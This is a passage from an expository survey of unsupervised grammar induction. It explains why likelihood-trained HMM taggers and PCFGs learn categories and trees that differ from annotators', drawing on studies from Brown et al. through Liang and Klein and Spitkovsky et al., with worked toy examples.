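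The difference barely affects many-to-one accuracy. Many-to-one matching maps {*the*, *wow*, *soon*} and {*a*} to determiner and the other two states to noun, which gets 16 of 18 words right, or 89 percent. One-to-one matching can map only one state to determiner and one to noun. The best assignment maps the mixed state to interjection or adverb and gets 9 words right, or 50 percent. Johnson matched states to tags greedily, taking the pairs with the largest overlap first. Here four pairs tie at four words each, so a greedy matcher could pair the mixed state with determiner and get only 8 words right, or 44 percent.

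A fifth state would not restore the annotator's categories. With the states {*the*}, {*dog*}, {*a*}, {*cat*} and {*wow*, *soon*}, the model gives every sentence exactly the probability it has in the corpus, so the log-likelihood reaches its maximum of −17.2 bits. *Wow* and *soon* still share a state, and because neither ever has a neighbor, separating them would not raise the likelihood.

### Likelihood as information between neighbors

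Researchers at IBM had already worked out what likelihood favors in a close relative of the HMM. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, were building language models for tasks such as speech recognition, and wanted to group words so that a model could predict sequences it had not seen before. Their model works like an HMM, except that each word of the vocabulary belongs to exactly one class. Writing c₁ and c₂ for the classes of two neighboring words w₁ and w₂, the average log-probability per word is

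L = Σ P(w₁, w₂) log [ P(c₂ | c₁) · P(w₂ | c₂) ]

Multiplying and dividing by P(c₂) inside the logarithm splits this into two sums:

L = Σ P(c₁, c₂) log [ P(c₂ | c₁) / P(c₂) ] + Σ P(w₂) log [ P(w₂ | c₂) · P(c₂) ]

Since each word has only one class, P(w₂ | c₂) · P(c₂) is just P(w₂), whatever the classes are. The second sum is therefore minus the entropy of the words, which no choice of classes can change. The first is the mutual information between neighboring classes, the average number of bits that knowing one class provides about the next. So for a long text,

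L = I(c₁; c₂) − H(w)

and the most likely grouping is the one whose neighboring classes tell the most about each other. Brown and colleagues also point out that if the model ignores context, the choice of classes has no effect on the likelihood at all, as happened with the noun and verb uses of *run* in the hand-worked EM step.

Mutual information can also be written as I(c₁; c₂) = H(c₂) − H(c₂ | c₁), the entropy of the classes minus the entropy that remains once the previous class is known. It can't exceed H(c₂), which is largest when the classes are equal in size, so evenly sized classes can carry more information about their neighbors. The Penn tags are far from equal in size. If six of the 45 tags cover 55 percent of the text, the entropy of the tags is at most about 4.8 bits, however evenly the other 39 divide the rest, compared with 5.5 bits for 45 equal classes.

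For the toy corpus, the formula is exact if we count the sentence boundary as a word with its own class. The corpus then has 28 steps from one item to the next and a word entropy of 2.48 bits per step, so the log-likelihood in bits is 28 × (mutual information − 2.48).

| Grouping | Words in each class | Class entropy (bits per step) | Mutual information (bits per step) | Log-likelihood (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
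| {*the*, *a*} {*dog*, *cat*} {*wow*} {*soon*} | 8, 8, 1, 1 | 1.91 | 1.58 | −25.2 |
| {*the*, *wow*, *soon*} {*dog*} {*a*} {*cat*} | 6, 4, 4, 4 | 2.21 | 1.67 | −22.7 |
| {*the*, *wow*} {*dog*} {*a*, *soon*} {*cat*} | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 2.22 | 1.61 | −24.4 |
| {*the*, *cat*} {*a*, *dog*} {*wow*} {*soon*} | 8, 8, 1, 1 | 1.91 | 0.72 | −49.2 |

The last grouping has the same class sizes as the annotator's tags but mixes determiners with nouns, and its likelihood is far lower than that of any other grouping, so likelihood does reflect grammatical structure. The third grouping is slightly more even than the second but less likely, so EM is not simply maximizing evenness.

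Maximum likelihood tends to split common categories because the most it can gain from splitting a class is proportional to the class's share of the text. If a class covering a share p is split in two, each of its words carries at most one extra bit and belongs to two neighboring pairs, so the split can add at most 2p bits per word of text to the mutual information. Merging two classes with a combined share of p can likewise lose at most 2p. Splitting a category that makes up a tenth of the text could therefore gain up to 0.2 bits per word, while merging two that together make up a thousandth loses at most 0.002. When the number of classes is fixed, merging rare categories and using the freed class to divide a common one often raises the likelihood.

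How much a split gains depends on whether the two halves have different neighbors, and in English they often do. Graça and colleagues give the example of *a* and *an*, which are both determiners but never precede the same words. When Brown and colleagues sorted a vocabulary of 260,741 words into 1,000 classes, one class held *Friday*, *Monday*, *Thursday* and the other days, and another held the months. The Penn Treebank tags both as proper nouns, along with the names of people and companies. The separate classes are sensible and predict text better than one large class of proper nouns, but they don't match the annotators' groups.

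Stratos trained a neural tagger directly on a mutual-information objective. One part of the system guesses a word's label from the word itself, and another guesses it from the two words on either side. If training only made the two guesses agree, both parts could give every word the same label. Stratos prevents this by also maximizing the entropy of the labels, which pushes the classes toward even sizes. His tagger averaged 78.1 percent many-to-one accuracy, compared with 65.6 for the clustering method of Brown and colleagues. But most of that advantage came from spelling. His best run scored 80.1 percent, and without the spelling component it dropped to 65.6. Without spelling, measuring information between neighbors gave many-to-one accuracy within a few points of EM's. Stratos did not report one-to-one accuracy on this corpus, so we can't tell from his results whether his labels were closer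 to the tags in size.

### How far the argument reaches

Likelihood training tends to spread words evenly across an HMM's states, but it does not always do so. A small change to the toy corpus reverses the result. Suppose the eight two-word sentences are "the dog", "the cat", "a dog" and "a cat", twice each. The annotator's tags still give −25.2 bits, which is now the best any model could do, because it matches the frequency of every sentence. The grouping with *the*, *wow* and *soon* in one state falls to −30.7 bits. When determiners and nouns combine freely, a word's tag predicts the next word as well as the word itself does, so splitting the annotator's categories gains nothing. Real text lies somewhere between the two corpora.

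The equation of Brown and colleagues also does not carry over exactly to an HMM, where a word may belong to several states. The HMM's likelihood sums over all the ways of assigning states to words, and it no longer divides into mutual information and a constant. This freedom gives the model a second way to spread words out. It can divide the occurrences of a single noun among several states, rather than dividing different nouns among them.

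Graça and colleagues measured how widely each word is spread across tags. For each word, they took the highest probability that each tag receives at any occurrence of the word, and added these up. A word that always has the same tag scores 1. A word like *stock*, clearly a noun in some places and a verb in others, scores 2. With the treebank's 45 tags, the average is 1.11. After EM training, the scores were far too high for almost all words, and common words tended to have some probability of appearing in every state.

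The model has more than enough parameters to spread words evenly across tags. After Graça and colleagues lowercased the text and pooled the words that occur only once, about 24,000 distinct words remained. With 45 states, that makes about 1.1 million emission probabilities for a text of 1.17 million words. They argue that a model this large can fit correlations that have nothing to do with grammar. They also note that methods that force each word to have one tag everywhere do about as well as methods that let the tag vary, even though words like *run* clearly need more than one.

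Some of the evenness Johnson measured may be left over from EM's starting point, because EM can settle at a local optimum. Johnson, like Graça and colleagues, started with nearly uniform probabilities, so all the states were about the same size before training. To test this explanation, one would have to compare the likelihood of EM's solution with that of a model fitted to the gold tags, but Johnson did not report the latter.

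## Why did likelihood training of phrase-structure grammars give implausible trees?

A PCFG can represent phrases nested inside phrases, which an HMM cannot do because it links each word only to its neighbors. After James Baker introduced the inside-outside algorithm in 1979, researchers could write down every possible rule over a fixed set of symbols, start from random probabilities, and let training push the probabilities of useless rules toward zero. They hoped the remaining rules would form a grammar of the language.

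Lari and Young (1990), in *The estimation of stochastic context-free grammars using the Inside-Outside algorithm*, gave this hope some early support. They generated 200 random palindromes, strings of two symbols that read the same in both directions, and used them to train a PCFG with five phrase symbols and all 135 possible rules, as well as a ten-state HMM with about as many parameters. The PCFG then correctly classified all 100 new strings as palindromes or non-palindromes, while the HMM got 53 right.

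Lari and Young warned that inside-outside, like EM for HMMs, might stop at a local optimum, and that it was slow. Its running time grows with the cube of the sentence length and the cube of the number of symbols. With 15 phrase symbols, there are 15³ = 3,375 ways to rewrite one symbol as two, and a 20-word sentence has 1,330 ways to choose a stretch of words and a point to split it. One inside pass therefore needs about 4.5 million products, compared with about 4,500 for a forward pass through a 15-state HMM.

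### Three hundred starts, three hundred grammars

In *Two Experiments on Learning Probabilistic Dependency Grammars from Corpora* (1992), Carroll and Charniak tested their program on sentences generated at random from a grammar they had written by hand, so they knew the right answer. It was a dependency grammar with 30 rules over eight word classes. This is a restricted kind of PCFG with one phrase symbol for each word class, so each rule lists, in order, the dependents that a noun or a verb takes. They used about 1,000 words of the generated sentences to propose rules and 9,000 to estimate the rules' probabilities. The program collected every rule with at most four symbols on its right-hand side that could be used in some analysis of a sentence. It worked from short sentences to longer ones, ran inside-outside at each stage, and deleted rules whose probability had fallen to 0.001 or less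 after a trial period.

Carroll and Charniak called the results "uniformly awful". In the true grammar a pronoun takes no dependents, but the program deleted that rule early on, and the most probable rule it kept for pronouns made a verb depend on the pronoun. The learned grammar still fitted the text quite well, at 1.245 bits per word on sentences of up to eight words. But the true grammar, after training on the same sentences, reached a lower 1.220 bits, so EM had not reached the best optimum.

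To see whether this was bad luck, Carroll and Charniak took all the rules proposed for sentences of up to eight words and trained them from 300 random settings. They got 300 different grammars, and none was the true one. Two grammars counted as the same only if they had the same rules and ranked the rules for every symbol in the same order, so some of the 300 may have been near-duplicates. The wrong grammars were probably not close to the true one, since Carroll and Charniak describe them as full of long rules that it lacked.

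A smaller example uses a corpus of five sentences, written as word classes: "noun verb", "verb noun", "verb", "determiner noun verb" and "verb determiner noun". Carroll and Charniak expected a grammar in which the determiner depends on the noun and the noun on the verb. The program instead attached both the determiner and the noun directly to the verb, with a separate verb rule for each sentence. Both grammars give every sentence a probability of one fifth, so their likelihoods are equal. Carroll and Charniak realized that a grammar with one rule per sentence always gets the highest likelihood any PCFG can reach on that corpus. Limiting rule length and estimating probabilities on a separate set of sentences guard against such memorizing, but neither had prevented the failure in the larger experiment.

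They then gave the program six restrictions on which classes could depend on which, including that a verb may not depend on a pronoun and a noun may not depend on a determiner. With these, the program recovered the true grammar by the time it reached sentences of 15 words.

### Equal fit, different trees

Pereira and Schabes, in *Inside-Outside Reestimation from Partially Bracketed Corpora* (1992), used hand-drawn brackets instead of prohibitions. They changed the inside-outside algorithm so that any phrase crossing a bracket in the training text gets probability zero. On text without brackets, the new algorithm is identical to the old one, so comparing training with and without brackets can measure what the brackets contribute.

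They converted 770 sentences from transcribed requests for air travel information to Penn Treebank tags and kept 70 for testing. The starting grammar had 15 phrase symbols and all 4,095 possible rules, with random probabilities. They trained it once on the raw tag sequences and once on the same sequences with treebank brackets. Cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability per word, is lower when a grammar fits the text better.

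| After 75 iterations | Raw text | Bracketed text |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| Bracketing accuracy on test sentences (percent) | 37.35 | 90.36 |

The grammar trained on raw text fitted the text very slightly better, but nearly two thirds of its phrases crossed a treebank phrase. Bracketing accuracy here is the share of predicted phrases that cross no treebank phrase. It is more lenient than F1 because it does not penalize extra divisions inside a flat treebank phrase. Training on raw text did not improve this accuracy overall during the 75 iterations.

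The raw-text grammar's mistakes reflected which kinds of words often appear next to each other in English. In "Tell me about the public transportation from SFO to San Francisco", it grouped *about* with *the*, then added *public*, then *transportation*. It put *Francisco* in a phrase with the final period, because a noun often comes right before a period. In "What is the cheapest fare I can get?" it made a phrase of *I can*. Pereira and Schabes had expected this kind of error, since an English pronoun is very likely to come just before a verb. They concluded that raw text leaves the tree structure undetermined, and that a grammar learned from it will match linguists' trees only by chance.

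They also returned to the palindromes. In the run they describe in detail, training on 100 raw strings produced no useful grammar in 40 iterations, whereas bracketed training produced a nearly optimal one in 21. The results depended heavily on the starting probabilities and on the sample of strings. Raw training occasionally reached the better fit, but its bracketing accuracy ranged from 15 to 69 percent, while that of bracketed training was always above 90 percent.

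### Why words that occur together end up in one phrase

Three years later, de Marcken, in *Lexical Heads, Phrase Structure and the Induction of Grammar*, explained why likelihood favors phrases like *about the*. His example is "walking on ice". Linguists group *on ice*, partly because it moves as a unit: one can say "it is on ice that I walked", but nothing similar works for *walking on*. A statistical grammar gains from grouping two words only if one helps to predict the other. If a rule generates the first word of a phrase and then the second word given the first, grouping two words saves exactly their mutual information I. With V, P and N for the verb, preposition and noun, and H for entropy, the two groupings cost

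walking (on ice): H(V) + H(P) + H(N) − I(P, N)

(walking on) ice: H(V) + H(P) + H(N) − I(V, P)

De Marcken expected verbs and prepositions to share more information than prepositions and nouns, because a verb largely determines which prepositions follow it, but he did not measure this. If he was right, the grouping *walking on* gives the higher likelihood, so even a learner that searches perfectly would choose it. The same thing happens with letters. A program that looked for words in English text without spaces proposed *edby*, because *-ed* and *by* often appear next to each other in passive sentences.

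His remedy was to label each phrase with its most important word, its head. The phrase *on ice* then relates to the verb as *on* does, so the linguists' grouping saves both I(V, P) and I(P, N). Linguists' trees are no longer at a disadvantage, though some wrong groupings save just as much.

Even with heads, EM usually missed the best grammar on a corpus that de Marcken designed to be easy. It had 1,000 three-word sentences, always with the classes A, B and C in that order and eight equally common words in each class. Knowing the first word gave one bit about the second, knowing the second gave 0.188 bits about the third, and the first gave nothing about the third. Four analyses compete at the start. (Those headed by B need an extra rule, which makes them much less probable.)

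| Analysis | Information it can use (bits) | Best possible fit (bits per word) | Product of rule probabilities after one EM step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heads B, B heads C | 1.188 | 2.604 | 1/64 |
| C heads B, B heads A | 1.188 | 2.604 | 1/64 |
| C heads A, A heads B | 1 | 2.667 | 1/32 |
| A heads C, C heads B | 0.188 | 2.937 | 1/32 |

Three independent words would take 9 bits, so the top two analyses, which capture 1.188 bits of information, need (9 − 1.188) / 3 = 2.604 bits per word. The last column follows from counting. Before training, all four analyses are equally probable, so each gets a quarter of every sentence. After the first step, a rule that occurs in two analyses, such as the one that lets B stand alone, has probability 1/2, and a rule that occurs in one has probability 1/4. The two analyses that put B at the bottom use more of the shared rules, which gives them an early advantage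 unrelated to how well they predict words. Of these two, the one where C heads A also captures the full bit between A and B, so it becomes the most probable. EM ended there in 12 of de Marcken's 20 runs and reached one of the two best grammars in the other eight.

Later iterations don't correct the mistake, because three symbols would have to change their preferred rules at the same time. Suppose the three rules of the leading analysis each have probability p, and the rival rules for "C heads B, B heads A" each have 1 − p. The rival predicts the third word better, about one chance in seven instead of one in eight. After an EM step, the odds in favor of each of the leading rules are

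new odds = (7/8) · (p / (1 − p))³

If p starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.75, then 0.96, then 0.9999. The cube has a larger effect than the factor of 7/8, so EM reaches the better grammar only if p starts below about 0.517. In this example the better grammar had the higher likelihood but EM failed to reach it, whereas in "walking on ice" an ordinary PCFG gives the wrong tree the higher likelihood.

The remedy of adding head words improved the trees only slightly on real text. De Marcken repeated the air travel experiment with his own set of starting rules. For grammars trained on raw text, head words lowered perplexity on test sentences from 92.9 to 72.1, a large improvement in prediction, but raised bracketing accuracy only from 72.7 to 74.8 percent. Both accuracies are much higher than the 37 percent that Pereira and Schabes reported, because his grammars had settled on trees that nearly always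 branch to the right. He suspected that EM had again missed the best grammar, or that the corpus was too small for head words to matter.

### Modeling stretches of words instead of rules

Klein and Manning (2002) gave up on learning rules in *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*. *Natural language grammar induction with a generative constituent-context model* (Klein and Manning, 2005), the longer version of this work, gives one reason. It repeats Carroll and Charniak's dependency-grammar experiment on Penn Treebank tags, starting from equal probabilities instead of random ones. This produced a better grammar, with an F1 of 48.2 percent, but trees that always branch right scored 60.0 on the same sentences. A grammar of the same form, estimated from the treebank's own trees, scored only 53.5. Such a grammar can't represent whether a verb combines with its object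 before its subject, so no training method could have made it a good parser.

Their constituent-context model first picks a binary tree for the sentence, with all binary trees equally likely. It then goes through every stretch of neighboring words, whether or not the stretch is a phrase in that tree, and generates the tags inside it and the two tags on either side of it:

P(S, B) = P(B) · ∏ P(inside tags | phrase or not) · P(outside tags | phrase or not)

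Here S is the sentence, B is the tree, and the product runs over all stretches. "Factory payrolls fell in September" has 14 binary trees. In the correct one, *in September* is a phrase, so the model generates its tags (IN NN) and its surroundings (a past-tense verb and the end of the sentence) from the probabilities for phrases. It generates the tags of *fell in* from the probabilities for non-phrases. The model generates each word many times, and some of its choices contradict each other, so the probabilities of all real sentences add up to less than one. EM can still fit the model in the usual way.

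The constituent-context model avoids the problem de Marcken described. A PCFG can capture the frequency of a pair of neighboring tags only by making the pair a phrase, whereas this model can learn that a frequent pair is not a phrase. When Klein and Manning ran a version with several classes of phrase, *of the* and *the first* were among the most frequent members of the non-phrase class. The model also learns from single words. A pronoun is always a phrase by itself and appears in the same contexts as longer noun phrases, which makes the model more likely to treat those longer sequences as phrases too.

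The starting point and the fixed set of trees also mattered. EM began from trees made by splitting the sentence at a random point and repeating this on each part. When Klein and Manning instead started by weighting all binary trees equally, which favors balanced trees, the model grouped subjects with verbs, as the PCFGs had done. When they let it learn how probable left- and right-branching trees are, its trees branched entirely one way.

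On the 7,422 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of at most ten words, with punctuation removed and treebank tags as input, the model's F1 was 71.1 percent, 11 points above a baseline that always branches right. A PCFG trained on treebank trees scored 82.1. Binary trees could score at most 87.7, because the treebank's trees are flatter. Likelihood and F1 rose together until training converged. But on 443 Chinese sentences, the best F1 did not coincide with the highest likelihood. The model's final F1 there was 36.8 percent, against 28.4 for the right-branching baseline. Replacing the treebank tags with automatically found word classes lowered the English score to 63.2.

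Only 15 percent of the *Wall Street Journal* sentences are that short. Golland, DeNero and Uszkoreit (2012) found in *A Feature-Rich Constituent Context Model for Grammar Induction* that the model's accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The model has a separate probability for every sequence of tags, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, so most long sequences are too rare for their probabilities to be estimated. They instead computed the probabilities from features that different sequences share, such as the first tag, the last tag, and both together. *The Venezuelan currency* and *this year* have different tag sequences, but both start with a determiner and end with a singular noun, so evidence that one is a phrase also counts for the other. They also used the tags to the left and right of a sequence as separate features.

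| Maximum sentence length | Original model | With shared features | Always branching right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 |
| 15 | 53.0 | 64.6 | 53.1 |
| 20 | 46.6 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| 30 | 39.9 | 50.3 | 42.6 |
| 40 | 33.7 | 47.6 | 40.5 |

All figures are F1 percentages from models trained and tested on sentences up to the given length. The features made no difference at ten words, where the original model already had enough data, but added 13.9 points at forty. Even so, the lead over right-branching trees shrank from ten points to seven, and the F1 of 47.6 was far below the 85.5 that the best possible binary trees would have scored.

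## Is the fault in the search or in the objective?

Bad trees can come from a faulty search or a faulty objective, and de Marcken's examples illustrate both. On his three-word corpus, EM usually missed the grammar with the highest likelihood. For "walking on ice", if he was right, even a perfect search would return the wrong tree. Better starting points or more computing can fix a bad search, but fixing a bad objective requires a different model or something other than likelihood to maximize.

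In *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, Liang and Klein (2008) identified four parts that make up the gap between the model EM returns and the true relation between sentences and their analyses.

1. Optimization error is the gap between the parameters where EM stops and the parameters with the highest likelihood on the training text. Unlimited computing would remove it.
2. Estimation error is the gap between those best parameters and the ones that would have the highest likelihood on an unlimited amount of text.
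3. Identifiability error arises when several parameter settings tie for the highest likelihood on unlimited text but imply different trees. It is the gap between the setting the learner happens to return and the best of the tied ones.
4. Approximation error is the gap that remains between the best of the tied settings and the truth.

Approximation error arises only when the model is misspecified. If the model family contained the process that produced the text, the true parameters would be among those with the highest likelihood on unlimited text, and the approximation error would be zero.

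Liang and Klein studied three models on *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank: an HMM with 45 states on 49,208 sentences, a PCFG with 11 phrase symbols on 7,424 sentences of at most ten words, and the DMV on 25,523 sentences of at most twenty. The PCFG and the DMV took the treebank's part-of-speech tags as input instead of words. Nobody can compute the ideal parameter settings in these definitions exactly, so Liang and Klein designed experiments in which one kind of error would outweigh the others.

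### Starting from the gold trees

To isolate approximation error, Liang and Klein (2008) started EM from parameters counted in the gold tags or trees, as Merialdo had done with his tagger, so EM did not have to find good parameters itself. The PCFG's likelihood rose while its F1 fell, and the HMM and the DMV behaved similarly. EM never lowers the likelihood, so some parameter settings must have a higher likelihood than the gold-tree parameters and give worse trees. Even a perfect search for the highest likelihood would not have stopped at the gold-tree parameters.

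Starting EM from the gold-tree parameters doesn't show where the global optimum is. EM moves to a nearby likelihood peak, and a higher peak elsewhere could have better trees.

In *Viterbi Training Improves Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*, Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues (2010) ran a similar test on the DMV. They started EM from the gold-tree parameters and trained on sentences up to a maximum length, which they varied from 1 to 45 words. They always tested on sentences of up to 40 words. EM lost as much as 19.1 points of attachment accuracy, and the loss was largest when the training set included the longest sentences. They blamed the model's independence assumptions, which give a little probability to many implausible trees. The number of trees grows exponentially with sentence length, and EM counts each tree in proportion to its probability, so on long sentences the implausible trees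 together can outweigh the right one.

Smith (2006), in *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure in Natural Language*, started EM from counts in up to 531 annotated sentences. Running EM on unannotated text improved on the parser built from those counts alone only when he had ten or fewer annotated sentences. He explained that the annotated sentences affect only the first iteration, after which the unannotated text alone determines the estimates.

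### What EM changes along the way

EM adjusts hundreds of thousands of parameters at once, so it is hard to tell from them how the trees have changed. Liang and Klein compared the trees or tags that the model predicted before and after each iteration. They discarded what the two predictions had in common and fitted a second statistical model to the differences. This model matches each new piece of structure to the old piece it probably replaced, giving more weight to pieces in nearly the same place and to replacements that occur often throughout the corpus. Its likelihood has no local optima, so its training can't get stuck in one. The output is a ranked list of replacements for each iteration.

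In the first iteration, EM reinforced the starting model's systematic mistakes. If the gold-count model predicts too many adjectives, the expected counts contain too many adjectives, and the M-step makes adjectives even more probable. In later iterations, EM's changes made the hidden structure more regular.

In the HMM, many of EM's early changes removed inconsistencies in the gold tags. Annotators had tagged modifiers such as *stock-index* sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives, and EM tended to move them all to the adjective state. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from EM being more consistent than the annotators. Other changes were plainly wrong. One state began with only the symbol *#*, which comes before numbers, and soon filled with proper nouns such as *Oct.* and *Chapter*, which also come before numbers. Reusing small states in this way leads to evenly sized categories.

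In the DMV, EM evened out the number of dependents that each head takes. Suppose a corpus contains only the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, as in "the big dog". In the gold tree, the determiner and the adjective both depend on the noun. The noun must generate these two different dependents from one distribution, which it can do with probability at most 1/4. After its first dependent, it must also continue once and stop once, which again has probability at most 1/4. The sentence's probability is therefore at most 1/16. If the noun instead takes only the adjective, and the adjective takes the determiner, every choice is always the same and the sentence can have probability 1. On the real corpus, the variance in the number of dependents per singular noun fell from 1.38 to 0.41 during training.

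A modal such as *will* needs a verb after it, but an adverb is optional. The model gets a higher likelihood when the modal generates exactly one verb and the adverb depends on the verb, whereas the gold trees attach the adverb to the modal.

In the PCFG, prepositional phrases moved from the noun they modified up to the verb, and infinitives such as *to run* became prepositional phrases. The second change was easy because the Penn Treebank uses the same tag for *to* as a preposition and as an infinitive marker. Each change made similar changes more likely in the next iteration.

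### When the model is right

A finite sample could cause some drift even if the model were correct, because parameters counted from a sample rarely maximize the sample's likelihood exactly. To measure this drift, Liang and Klein fitted each model to gold data, treated the fitted model as the truth, and generated new sentences from it. The true model therefore belonged to the model family, so approximation error was zero.

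For the HMM, they measured the distance between the learned and true parameters as an average difference in probability, weighted by how often the model uses each parameter. The distance is zero when the two models are identical, and its maximum is one. Because the states have no names, the right distance is the smallest over all ways of matching the 45 learned states to the 45 true ones. There are about 10⁵⁶ such matchings, and finding the smallest distance exactly is intractable, so they computed a lower and an upper bound.

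| Sentences generated | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters counted with the tags visible | 0.003–0.005 | 0.0006–0.001 | 0.0003–0.0005 | 0.0001–0.0002 |
| The same parameters after 100 EM iterations without tags | 0.022–0.049 | 0.018–0.039 | 0.008–0.016 | 0.002–0.004 |

EM without tags moved the parameters much further from their true values than sampling noise alone had, but the distance was small and shrank with more text. A large corpus can therefore fix estimation error, at least for this HMM.

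Liang and Klein then compared EM from the supervised start with EM from nearly uniform probabilities, which has to find the structure without supervision. The difference measures optimization error, and it also shrank as the corpus grew. With enough generated text, both starts reached about 90 percent accuracy for the HMM and 85 percent for the DMV. The PCFG was still ten points less accurate from the uniform start, though they believed that more text could narrow this gap too.

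These results make local optima look like less of a problem than Carroll and Charniak's 300 random starts did, which used a much smaller generated corpus. Liang and Klein suggest that the likelihood surface becomes smoother with more text because the counts are less noisy. On real newspaper text, the gap between the supervised and uniform starts also narrowed for the HMM. But EM made the supervised start less accurate there, so the uniform start was only approaching a model that had already got worse.

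### When several grammars tie

Even unlimited text and a perfect search would not determine the parameters if different grammars produced the same distribution over sentences. Renaming the states of an HMM is a harmless case. Liang and Klein describe two harmful ones. If an HMM with K states produced the text, a learner with K + 1 states can split any one state in two without changing the likelihood. A PCFG trained on text from an HMM can match the HMM's distribution equally well with trees that always branch left or always branch right.

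Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, checked several standard parsing models for such ties numerically. They treated each probability that could be estimated from unlimited text as a function of the model's parameters, and collected the derivatives in a matrix, the Jacobian. If the rank of this matrix is lower than the number of free parameters, the parameters can generally change in some direction without changing any of these probabilities.

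The tagger for *dog*, *eat* and *run* is a small example. It has three free parameters: P(noun), P(*run* | noun) and P(*run* | verb). The text gives three word probabilities, but only two are free because they add up to one. The rank is therefore at most two, which leaves one direction undetermined, the split of *run* between nouns and verbs.

Hsu and colleagues found that the general PCFG is not identifiable, so better search and more text can't fix all of the trouble with PCFGs. The finding doesn't tell us how much the trees differ between grammars that tie in likelihood. For restricted kinds of PCFG, Hsu and colleagues devised unmixing, which estimates the parameters without climbing a likelihood surface and so avoids local optima. Clark (2021), in *Strong learning of some Probabilistic Multiple Context-Free Grammars*, lists later work on recovering an HMM or a PCFG from its strings alone.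 For PCFGs, any such method must also assume a restricted class, since the general class isn't identifiable. All these methods assume that a grammar of the chosen class produced the text, so they don't address approximation error.

### Does higher likelihood pick out better trees?

If search were the only problem, the runs that reached the highest likelihood should have the best trees. Smith tested this with his version of the DMV on 5,301 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to ten words, represented as treebank tags. He ran EM from 100 random parameter settings.

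EM improved accuracy from most of Smith's random initial settings, but the trained models had nearly the same likelihood and very different accuracies, which he called "particularly damning" for maximum likelihood. The correlation between the likelihood of the training text and attachment accuracy on test sentences was 0.12 before training and 0.40 after, so likelihood accounted for about 16 percent of the variance in accuracy among the trained models. When Smith used annotated sentences to choose among the trained models, he got 63.4 percent of the links right. Choosing by likelihood on unannotated sentences did much worse. Attaching every word to its neighbor, in the better of the two directions, got 39.5 percent right.

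Both are at fault here. The likelihood surface has many local optima, so the result depends on the search, but EM had also reached a fairly good parser that could not be picked out by its likelihood. The experiment leaves open whether there are much higher peaks that none of the 100 starts reached. Smith's three deliberately chosen starting points offer some hope that such peaks would give better parsers. The one that reached the lowest cross-entropy, 25.16 bits per sentence, also had the highest accuracy, 41.7 percent, while the other two both ended at 26.07 bits and about 23 percent. But one of those two had started at 31.0 percent accuracy and got worse as its cross-entropy fell from 30.60 bits.

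Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun (2026), in *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development*, tested whether a learner does better if grammatical categories become available in stages, as some theories of child development propose. They extracted 1,387 phrase rules from the gold trees of 126,152 sentences that adults had spoken to children. They gave the learner these rules without probabilities, which it estimated from the plain sentences using a variant of EM that adds prior counts. In one condition, the learner had all the rules from the start. In the other two, the rules were introduced in five stages, beginning either with simple noun and verb phrases ("Growing") or with interjections and other material from conversation ("Inward").

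| Grammar | F1 (percent) | Log-likelihood per token of child speech | Divergence from reference rule probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, with probabilities from the gold trees | – | −6.182 | 0 |
| All rules from the start | 80.00 | −6.029 | 0.193 |
| Growing, setting with the best F1 | 81.21 | −6.055 | 0.256 |
| Inward, same setting | 79.35 | −6.094 | 0.274 |

These grammars rank differently by F1 than by likelihood. Growing beats Inward on both measures, consistently across 72 matched pairs of settings. But the grammar that had all its rules from the start has the highest likelihood and only the second-best F1. Its F1 is just 1.2 points below Growing's on 1,000 sentences, and the Growing figure comes from the best of its 72 settings. Growing's average F1 across settings was 80.6.

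The reference grammar gave child speech a lower likelihood than the learned grammars did, which resembles the start-from-gold result but is weaker evidence. Marcheva-Nash and colleagues never started training from the reference probabilities, and they did not report the reference grammar's F1, so we can't tell whether its trees were better. They also measured likelihood on the children's sentences, but the grammars had learned from adults' speech to the children. The study gives little evidence on whether the search or the objective is at fault, but it shows that likelihood can be a misleading way to choose among grammars that share the annotators' rules.

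### Would a perfect search help?

Finding the global optimum and scoring its trees could show whether the search or the objective is at fault, but this is out of reach for an ordinary grammar and corpus. Shay Cohen and Noah Smith proved in 2010 that finding or even approximating the optimum is NP-hard for Viterbi training of PCFGs, so no known algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. Viterbi training is a simplified form of EM. Its E-step finds the single most probable tree for each sentence instead of weighing all of them, and its M-step counts rules as if those trees were gold. It therefore raises the probability of the best trees rather than the likelihood of the sentences. The proof covers only the worst case and doesn't show how good the trees at the optimum would be.

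Gormley and Eisner (2013), in *Nonconvex Global Optimization for Latent-Variable Models*, tried to find the global optimum for a dependency model. They used branch-and-bound, which divides the parameter space into regions and computes an upper bound on the objective in each one. It discards any region whose bound is below the best solution found so far and divides the others further. Given enough time, it would reach the global optimum to within a chosen margin. If stopped early, it still returns its best solution and a limit on how much better any other could be. It sometimes found better solutions than Viterbi training with random restarts in the same time, but it was not yet practical, so it has not shown how accurate the model at the global optimum would be.

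Spitkovsky and colleagues studied the question with examples small enough to solve by hand. They point out that training raises the probability of the sentences, the parser outputs the most probable tree for each sentence, and the score depends on the gold tree. Nothing guarantees that the same parameters are best for all three.

In one example, every sentence consists of three identical words. In half of the sentences, the gold tree makes each word depend on the word before it, and in the other half on the word after it. Fitting the DMV to these trees gives each word a one-in-three chance of having a dependent on each side, and no chance of having two on the same side. The model can't represent that all the links in a sentence point the same way, so it gives equal probability to five trees, including three that never occur. Choosing among them at random gets 40 percent of the heads right.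 A grammar in which words take dependents only on the right always produces the same tree and gets 50 percent right.

Under the model fitted to the gold trees, each of the five trees has probability (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)² = 16/729, so a sentence has probability 80/729, or 0.110. If words in the rival grammar take a right-hand dependent two times in three, a sentence has probability (2/3)² · (1/3) = 0.148. The rival has the higher likelihood even though it gives half of the gold trees zero probability, and more text or a better search would not change that. The rival is also the better parser here, so a higher likelihood than the gold-tree model's is not in itself a sign of worse trees.

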